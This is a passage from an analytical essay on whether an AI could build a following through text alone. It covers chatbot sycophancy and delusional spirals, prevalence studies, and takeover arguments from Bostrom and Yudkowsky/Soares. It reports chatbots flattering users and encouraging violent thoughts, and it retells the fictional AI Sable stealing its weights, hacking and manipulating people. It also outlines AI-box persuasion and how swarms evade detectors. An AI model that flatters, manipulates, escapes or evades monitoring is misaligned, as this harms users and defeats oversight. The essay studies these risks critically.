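The model's next reply is based partly on this one, and a memory feature can bring the suspicion into next week's chat as background. Owen's sister tells him that he is imagining things. He finds the chatbot more understanding, so he confides in her less. The next time he raises the subject, he is surer of himself and has fewer people to contradict him.

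*Technological folie à deux* (2025) compares chatbot-related delusions to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. To test this, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot, and each copy's statements strengthened the other's. This shows that the feedback can occur between two models, but a real user might interrupt it by losing interest, changing the subject or ending the conversation.

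#### Could a rational person fall for it?

People who aren't gullible may also get caught in such a loop. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even this user could become dangerously confident in a false belief, partly because of the chatbot's sycophancy.

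Some invented numbers show how agreement can mislead a careful reasoner. Owen starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that he is right, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, as an impartial adviser might be. Each time it agrees, he should then double the odds:

- After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, or a 78% chance.
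- After ten they are 1,024 to 9, or more than 99%.

If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still put the probability at 10%. His arithmetic was correct, but he wrongly assumed that the chatbot was more likely to agree if the claim was true.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated preventing the chatbot from making false claims and warning the user that it might be sycophantic. The problem persisted with both remedies. Accuracy alone may not be enough because a chatbot can mention only the true facts that suit the user's theory.

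*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes the loop with equations for how a user's belief changes over time. In the model, outside evidence can reverse the spiral if it is strong and authentic enough. Losing contact with other people would therefore be particularly harmful, since Owen's sister can't correct a suspicion he no longer tells her about. But like the simulations, the model shows only what follows from its assumptions.

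#### Evidence from real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

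Affirmation is common in these logs, but without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much less common it is in conversations that end well. Conversations continued for much longer after messages of love or friendship, but it is unclear whether these messages kept people talking or people wrote them because they were already absorbed. A language model did most of the labelling, and it agreed only moderately with human readers, though about as well as they agreed with one another.

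Clinical studies have so far mostly described patients without testing the loop. The same paper cites a case study of one person and Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatrists' notes. The review found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health.

Chail's case partly fits the loop. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, so hardly anyone else could challenge his plan. Wongbandue's case does not fit, because he exchanged few messages and his family were in the house arguing with him. A direct lie from the chatbot was enough, without a long build-up of agreement.

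*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that sycophancy deserves attention but objects that most accounts of it cover only how chatbots confirm beliefs. Chail's messages support this objection. He asked Sarai whether it loved him and whether he was a good person, and its answers may have mattered to him as much as anything it wrote about the plan.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis

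News reports cannot show how common such cases are. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users may be in both groups.

Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, set the first figure beside ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Together they give a head count:

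800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

For emotional attachment, the same calculation gives 1.2 million.

The 560,000 are people whose messages OpenAI's detection system flagged as worrying, which is not a diagnosis. OpenAI warns that when something is this rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If only 200 in every million users were in such a state, for example, the system might catch 180 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, that would add about 500 people. The total would be about 680 in a million, or 0.07%, and nearly three quarters of them would be false alarms. The real error rates may be quite different, and the system also misses people, so the true number could be higher or lower than 560,000.

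Even a perfect count of chatbot users with psychosis would not show whether chatbots caused it. Some were ill before they opened ChatGPT, and people also have psychotic episodes without using chatbots. Showing a chatbot's effect would require comparing its users with similar people who did not use one.

The figure also counts what users wrote, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI tested the replies separately, on more than 1,000 mental health conversations chosen for their difficulty. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. So a user can show signs of psychosis and get a reply that gently disagrees, and then the loop may never start.

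### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied both sides of about 1.5 million consumer chats on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They call a user disempowered when the user holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mainly had Claude models rate each chat's potential to have these effects. In a check, more than 95% of the models' ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

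The table shows the rates for severe potential, rounded as in Anthropic's summary, and how often the chats contained signs that the harm had happened.

| Type | What happens in the chat | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 chats | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the model | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
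| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to the model | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Chats with signs of actual harm can outnumber the severe cases in the last row because they include chats with only moderate potential for harm. Actual harm is probably undercounted, since someone who regrets following the model's advice may never come back to say so. Moderate or severe potential for harm was most common in chats about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with fewer than 1% of chats about software.

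The rate for severe reality distortion, 0.076%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness during a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted individual chats in which the model could have misled someone, whether or not that person was ill.

Their findings support the first half of the loop. In chats with potential for reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, and outright invention was rare. Users mostly looked for agreement and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the chat went on. The researchers saw each chat on its own, so they could not test whether memory carried a belief into later chats or whether users lost touch with other people.

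In a separate set of more than 500,000 chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did chats in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Chats in which users had acted against their own values got a lower share than average, often because the users had already begun to regret it. The higher ratings fit OpenAI's suspicion that its thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophantic update of April 2025.

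Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated chats between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude models, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers could not tell which of these explained the rise.

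### Why isolated believers are not a following

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% means that about one in 1,400 users shows possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In a town with 20,000 weekly users, that would be about 14 people. One might believe that his neighbours are spying on him, another that she has overturned modern physics, and a third that the chatbot is an angel. They would have no common aim and no reason to know about each other.

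Sharma and colleagues also found users acting separately. In one group of about 50 cases, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, each dealing with the people and problems in their own life. Counting such cases measures harm, but not whether the users could act together.

To become a following, the people in these cases would first need to care about the same persona or cause. A single widely used model can cause this by giving many people similar ideas, as happened with the Spiral personas. They would then have to find one another, and someone would have to organise them. An ordinary chatbot is poorly suited to this because what it remembers about one user does not carry over into another user's chats. It would need a channel between users, such as a forum where they post its messages or an email account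 of its own.

Some delusions would also make organising harder. A man who thinks everyone around him is part of a plot will suspect a stranger who offers to help, and Chail hid his plan from almost everyone he knew.

One of the 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* tried to found a church, and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. But many of the 19 belonged to the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and came to the study through it.

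## The argument that text is enough, and the objections

Nothing connected the people in the delusion cases to one another, so each acted alone. Several writers on AI have argued that a sufficiently capable model could make such connections itself, with words as its only means. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Some human leaders have won followers and moved them to act through text alone.
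2. Models persuade people in text at least as well as humans do.
3. One model can talk with millions of people at once.
4. All of those conversations could serve a single goal.
5. The people it reached would keep acting together when others opposed them.

If all five are true, a text-only model could lead a movement. If only some are, it might still collect signatures or draw a crowd to a single meeting.

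### Bostrom, Harari, and Yudkowsky and Soares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six skills that would help an AI that started out as software take control of the world. One was social manipulation, which the AI could use to recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it and persuade governments to adopt a policy. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these skills, notes that Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. He was writing about a machine far more capable than GPT-4o, so the behaviour of today's chatbots neither confirms nor refutes his argument.

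Bostrom also gave a reason to expect an AI to stick to one goal. Unlike human conspirators, a single unified AI has no partners who might betray it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in The Economist in April 2023 that people had mostly feared machines that used physical force, and had overlooked what a machine could do with language (*Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*). Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his warning that AI tools could mass-produce "scriptures for new cults". As far as he knew, people had written all the posts that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory revered, and bots had only helped to spread them. He thought a future cult might revere texts that no human wrote.

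Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the fullest version of the argument that text is enough. They answer the objection that an AI has no hands by saying that humans do, and that an AI can pay them. In their fictional scenario, an AI called Sable befriends lonely users. It also finds someone to open a social media account for it and makes the request seem like that person's own idea. Some people already meet online to ask AIs what to do, and they invite Sable in, so it doesn't need to found a cult. It builds their trust by giving them tasks that are usually fun and harmless.

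Their real-life example is Truth Terminal. They say it had 250,000 admiring followers, some of whom would do what it wanted "for free, for the laughs". On the day they wrote the passage, an online tracker valued its cryptocurrency at $51,107,958, and they conclude that it could easily have hired people. But Ayrey chose among its posts, people controlled its wallets, and anyone who owned its coins could profit by spreading its jokes. The case shows that people will give an AI money and attention, but not that the bot could have used either for a plan of its own.

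Yudkowsky tested one part of the argument long before chatbots could hold a proper conversation. In 2002, according to an article in The Spectator, he played a confined AI and had two hours in an online chat to persuade a person to let it out, with nothing of value to offer. At least two of the gatekeepers let it out, despite a warning that it was dangerous to humanity. Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody else can check what worked. The gatekeepers also had little to lose by opening an imaginary box.

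### Satoshi Nakamoto

Two anonymous writers are the usual examples of leadership through text alone. One is Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, whose identity is still unknown. On 31 October 2008, Nakamoto sent a cryptography mailing list a link to a nine-page paper on electronic cash that would work without a bank. Nakamoto released the program in January 2009 and over the next two years wrote emails and more than 500 forum posts, mostly about technical matters. None of the early developers reported meeting Nakamoto or hearing their voice during that time.

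In response, people ran the program on their own computers, corrected its code and tried to get others to accept the coins. They also sometimes deferred to Nakamoto's judgement. In December 2010, after payment companies had cut off WikiLeaks, some users wanted the site to take donations in bitcoin. Nakamoto appealed to WikiLeaks not to, arguing that the project was too small to survive the attention. Its founder, Julian Assange, later wrote that WikiLeaks had agreed with this analysis and put off accepting bitcoin until the following June.

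People who used their own names did much of the other work. Hal Finney, a respected cryptographer, ran the program in its first days and received the first payment. Martti Malmi, a Finnish student, helped run the website. Gavin Andresen, a programmer, set up a site that gave bitcoins to newcomers, and then took over as lead developer. Nearly all of Bitcoin's growth came after Nakamoto stopped posting in public in December 2010 and, a few months later, told a developer that the project was in good hands.

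Nakamoto offered a working program as well as words, and users could inspect its code without having to trust its author. Like GOAT's buyers, early adopters stood to make money if others joined. Bitcoin therefore shows that an unseen writer can recruit capable people to a useful and potentially profitable project. A language model could in principle do the same, since it can write both papers and code, but it would need an invention as good as Bitcoin.

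Nakamoto's writing also failed to keep the followers united. From about 2015 they argued over how many transactions each block of Bitcoin's ledger should hold. Both camps quoted Nakamoto's old posts, and in August 2017 one camp left and launched a rival currency, Bitcoin Cash.

### Q and the people who explained the posts

The other example is Q, who offered no invention. On 28 October 2017 an anonymous user wrote on the message board 4chan that moves to arrest Hillary Clinton were already under way. The writer, who soon began signing as Q, claimed to be a government insider and described a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of powerful child abusers. Nearly 5,000 posts followed over the next three years, first on 4chan and then on a similar site, 8chan, and its successor. Many were cryptic fragments or strings of questions, and the firm predictions they did make failed.

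Followers spent thousands of hours decoding these posts. They made videos, wore the letter Q to Trump's rallies and ran for Congress. A few committed crimes. In June 2018 an armed man blocked a bridge near the Hoover Dam with a home-made armoured truck and demanded that the government release a report Q's followers believed it was hiding. Some followers gave up far more than companion app users do when they complain online, so Q's writing is good evidence that text can inspire loyalty.

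QAnon is weaker evidence that text did this alone. NBC News reported in 2018 that three people had brought the posts from 4chan to a wider public in the first weeks: Tracy Diaz, who already had an audience on YouTube, and two 4chan moderators, Paul Furber and Coleman Rogers. They explained the posts in videos and set up a Reddit forum, where people who would never have visited 4chan could find them. In 2022 The New York Times reported that two teams of language analysts had compared Q's style with that of several suspects. Both teams concluded that Furber had probably written the early posts himself, which would mean he had been explaining his own writing, and that Ron Watkins, who helped to run 8chan, had probably written later ones. Both men denied it.

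Q also had little to do with the most consequential thing the followers did together. Many of them were in the crowd that attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but Q had posted nothing since 8 December. Trump had invited people to Washington and named the date. In the terms used for GPT-4o and the other cases, Q was an author and an object of devotion, while other people did most of the organising.

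This limits Harari's comparison. A model could easily write posts in Q's style, but writing the posts took less effort than any other part of QAnon. The model would also have needed Diaz's audience to replace her.

### Rallies arranged from St Petersburg

A less famous case comes closer to organising by text. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed people to pose as Americans on social media. Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, described in his 2019 report how the company's staff arranged rallies in American cities. They announced an event from a fake account and messaged the account's followers. They then asked someone who showed interest to coordinate it on the day, usually explaining that the account's supposed owner had another engagement. Some rallies drew few people or none, and others drew hundreds. For one series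 of rallies, the company paid one American to build a cage on a truck and another to sit in it dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform.

The staff chose the aim, the date and the roles, and they found their human intermediaries by writing to them. This was organising in the full sense, although each event lasted only an afternoon. They had also spent months building pages about causes Americans already cared about, and they had an advertising budget.

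The same operation could gather a crowd, but it seems not to have changed minds. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite research on its 2016 Twitter campaign that found 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The petition trials suggested something similar, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

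Text alone has therefore been enough to arrange single events, but the two anonymous writers with lasting followings both depended on publicly identified people who had audiences and, in Bitcoin's case, a financial stake.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

The premise about persuasion has the best evidence. In typed conversations, models have moved opinions more than champion debaters and raised more money than professional canvassers, though most of these effects faded within months. Sceptics mostly dispute how much these results matter.

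The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the reasons given for it, and ask whether its source is competent and what the source stands to gain. He calls this open vigilance. On his reading of the evidence, propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail when they contradict what their audience thinks, and seem to succeed when they tell people what they want to hear. In 2018, for example, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was about zero.

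Mercier adds that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was hiding abused children. We would expect anyone who truly believed this to call the police or break in. One man did turn up with a rifle, but other believers left the restaurant a one-star review. This objection weakens both the premise about persuasion and the one about staying together, because a leader whose followers don't act on their beliefs has little more than an audience.

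Mercier's account can be reconciled with the trials, because he holds that people do change their minds when they get good reasons, especially when they can argue back. A model can answer each objection a person raises, which a television advertisement can't do. The most persuasive models were also the ones that made the most factual claims. On this view, a model can move someone a long way towards a position supported by good arguments, but will struggle to talk them into something that serves only the model.

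However, vigilance has two weak points. First, people can judge whether an argument looks sound but often can't check its facts, and the models that made the most claims also got more of them wrong. Second, people trust a source that has been right before. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year to fix her spreadsheets and understand her blood tests has good reason to think it competent, and she may extend that trust to subjects where it isn't warranted. No persuasion trial has lasted long enough to measure this.

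In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They complain that tests of persuasion ask participants to give up either nothing or a small bonus to charity, which plenty of people would do anyway. The later donation trial with professional canvassers has the same weakness, because participants gave part of a bonus to a well-known charity.

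Nobody is likely to run the experiment that would settle the matter, because no ethics board would let a model try to persuade volunteers to hand over their savings. Romance fraud shows that human writers can persuade some people to do this with typed messages over several months. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right to predict that models will not be much better at this than fraudsters, a model that equalled a skilled fraudster could work on far more people at once.

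#### Tic-tac-toe or Go

These objections reflect a disagreement about how much room there is for improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that extra intelligence soon stops helping in tic-tac-toe, because a person can learn every possible game, while in chess and Go a stronger player keeps finding surprising moves. They expect intelligence to help most where people understand the rules least, and they consider the human mind one of the least understood areas. People can now construct optical illusions that nobody could have made fifty years ago, and an AI might similarly construct illusions of memory or reasoning. On whether it could hack a brain this way, they write, "Maybe, maybe not. We don't know."

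Mercier's account suggests that persuasion is closer to tic-tac-toe than to chess. A listener can always say no, and unlike a chess player, she doesn't have to keep playing. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that intelligence generally leads to power. He notes that our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but no mastery over it, and the same might be true of a superintelligent AI and us.

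The trials slightly support a ceiling on persuasion, since bigger models were only moderately more persuasive. But they measured single conversations with human-built models. Neither side can test its claim about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and evidence about today's chatbots does little to settle who is right.

### Reaching millions, and being noticed

Nobody disputes that a language model can talk with millions of people at once. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), an article on generative AI, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier question whether this matters. They argue that anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they could read, so producing more changes little. A small minority of people consume most misinformation, because it suits their politics or their distrust of institutions. Simon and his co-authors also doubt that better fakes or messages tailored to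 individuals would make much difference. The *Levers* experiments have since supported their doubt about tailoring.

Their argument is strongest for content that people receive without asking for it. Charities, for example, ignored emails from the AI Village's agents. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people choose to talk to them. These users want company or help with an essay, though, and a model that kept bringing up a political cause would be a worse product. Even so, a movement needs only a small minority of people.

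An invented number shows how far scale helps. Suppose that one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would cross town on a Saturday for a cause that the model suggested:

800,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 8,000 people

That is a large group for signing petitions, sending money or posting online, which people can do from anywhere. But physical gatherings need people who are close together, and a city with a thousandth of all users would have only eight of these people.

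To find the 8,000, the model would also have to make its suggestion to all 800 million people. Some of the rest would post screenshots, and the company would find out within hours. The model could stay discreet only by working out beforehand who was likely to agree, perhaps from what it remembered of their earlier chats, and approaching no one else.

### Who sets the single goal?

In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues describe how many apparently separate conversations could serve one goal. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. One adversary could run thousands of these personas.

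A swarm works mainly by imitating public opinion. Suppose Maria reads 30 posts on her town's forum against a planned reservoir, all apparently from different neighbours. If one operator's agents wrote 25 of them, she has heard from only five neighbours and the operator. She will still tend to count 30 opinions, because people take the views of those around them as evidence. Older botnets also imitated public opinion, but they were easy to detect because they repeated the same text on a fixed schedule. Agents can argue with each other, use local slang and answer Maria's questions.

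This is a different kind of influence from leadership. Maria doesn't become loyal to a persona, or even know that one exists. If she joins a protest, she will do it for the valley and for the neighbours she thinks agree with her. A swarm could add to a movement's numbers online without winning any followers of its own.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms reward and moderate posts. They also mention trends that may reduce the harms, such as growing distrust of unverified content and a move to smaller communities. They cite deepfakes from the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but deepfakes are forged recordings, and no documented swarm with all five features has yet brought people onto the streets.

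#### A human operator

In nearly all of the paper's examples, a human actor such as a political party or foreign government sets the objective, and the agents carry out the work. This is the Internet Research Agency's method at much lower cost. It would make the premise about a single goal true, but the movement's leader would be a human using the agents as tools.

A company can also give its own chatbot an aim with a few lines of instructions. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about unrelated things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that told it to give a particular answer on a political topic. That one edit put the same message into many conversations. Users noticed the same day because the replies were so out of place. A subtler instruction,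 such as always describing one party's plans a little more warmly, would be much harder to spot.

#### A model with its own aim

The original argument needs more than this, because the goal has to come from the model. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they have similar tendencies, and the Spiral personas show how far these can go without any plan. But to give a user in Leeds and a user in Lisbon different parts of one job, the copies would have to exchange information, and an ordinary chatbot's conversations are closed off from one another.

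Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this gap by having Sable steal its own weights and run a hidden copy on 2,000 processors. This copy keeps the important memories, collects opportunities and sends plans to the other copies. Sable pays for what it needs by raiding bank accounts and taking jobs under false names, and it breaks into AI companies to slow down its rivals. The scenario may be possible, but it no longer shows that text is enough, because Sable's followers are one resource among many and most of its power comes from hacking.

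Schroeder and colleagues also consider whether swarms could develop into loosely governed "societies" with their own norms and division of labour. Such a society might abandon the limits its makers built in, but it might also abandon the operator's objective or split into groups with different goals. Bostrom's AI is unified and so faces no risk from partners, but thousands of personas that adapt separately may not stay unified.

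A shared goal also leaves traces. Current detectors look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, and Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such checks continuously and open them to public audit. Swarms would respond by imitating the irregular rhythms of real campaigners. The researchers accept that no detector will catch everything and hope to make manipulation more expensive. They also want to avoid flagging genuine grassroots campaigns, since people who care about the same thing often post at the same time.

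### Staying together under opposition

Most of the evidence against the argument concerns its last premise. Sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 article *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* examines what separates people who take part in dangerous activism from those who only intend to. It focuses on Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought mostly white students from the North to Mississippi to register Black voters. As the campaign began, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers. McAdam used the original application forms to compare more than 700 people who went with about 240 who were accepted but stayed at home.

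Both groups believed strongly in the cause, and their stated attitudes hardly differed. Those who went had belonged to more organisations, had more experience of activism and knew more people who were going. McAdam could see which applicants had friends going because the forms had asked them to list people who should be kept informed of their activities. A student whose close friend was also going would have had company in danger, and would have had to explain herself to that friend if she dropped out.

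Everyone in the comparison had already applied, so changing opinions could not explain who went. A model that can only persuade would have done little to keep applicants from dropping out. Those who think text is enough could reply that users also form close bonds with a persona, and that some have made real sacrifices for one. But the bonds that seem to have mattered were with others who faced the same risk, and a persona could not go to Mississippi with the applicants.

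A model might get around this by introducing its followers to each other or asking them to bring friends. The volunteer who put together a group for the AI Village's park clean-up did so without the agents having to ask. But friendships take time to grow, and once people have them, they can organise without the model.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci found a related weakness in movements that gathered people easily. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), she describes the 2013 protests at Gezi Park in Istanbul, which grew within days through social media. The protesters ran a kitchen, a library and a clinic, but when the government offered to talk, they had no agreed way to choose representatives or decide what to accept. Tufekci calls this inability to change course a tactical freeze. She contrasts Gezi with the American civil rights movement, whose members spent years in meetings and on tedious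 logistics. The Black residents of Montgomery boycotted their city's buses for 381 days and ran their own car pool. That work taught them to make decisions together and trust them.

A model that sent every invitation and drew up every rota could leave its followers weaker in this way, because they would never do the work that builds these habits. But protesters in a tactical freeze have no one to make decisions, and a model could at least offer a decision within seconds. It could poll every participant overnight, summarise what they wanted and propose a set of demands.

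The protesters might not accept the model's proposal, and sycophancy would make agreement harder. If one camp wants to accept the government's offer and the other wants to stay in the park, each can ask its own copy of the model and get an answer that supports its position. Both sides among Bitcoin's users found support in Nakamoto's posts, even though they were reading the same fixed set. A model that wrote new answers for each follower might divide them faster.

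Opponents can also attack the model itself. Some human leaders have gone on writing from prison, but a company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the campaign to keep it, and posts about the Spiral fell sharply afterwards. An open model that followers can run on their own machines would be harder to remove, though any follower could then change its character.

QAnon faced both kinds of pressure. After the attack on the Capitol, Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts that had spread its material, while Q stayed silent. Some believers gave up when Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and others found new explanations. That November, hundreds gathered in Dallas hoping to see John F. Kennedy Jr, who had died in 1999, and some stayed for weeks. Michael Protzman, who had built his own following online, had urged them to come and was there with them.

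Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends less on lasting unity than the five premises suggest. In their story, a laboratory worker loses sleep because a neighbour plays the bagpipes all night, on a dare from a small online "AI cult". The worker then blames his sore throat on tiredness and doesn't realise he has caught an engineered virus. The piper did one silly thing on one night and never learned what it was for, so his loyalty was never tested. Workers on RentAHuman are in much the same position. An AI that used people in this way would avoid McAdam's and Tufekci's objections, but it would have hired workers or willing pranksters rather than a movement. It would also have to work out in advance how all the errands fitted together, because none of the people involved could correct the plan.
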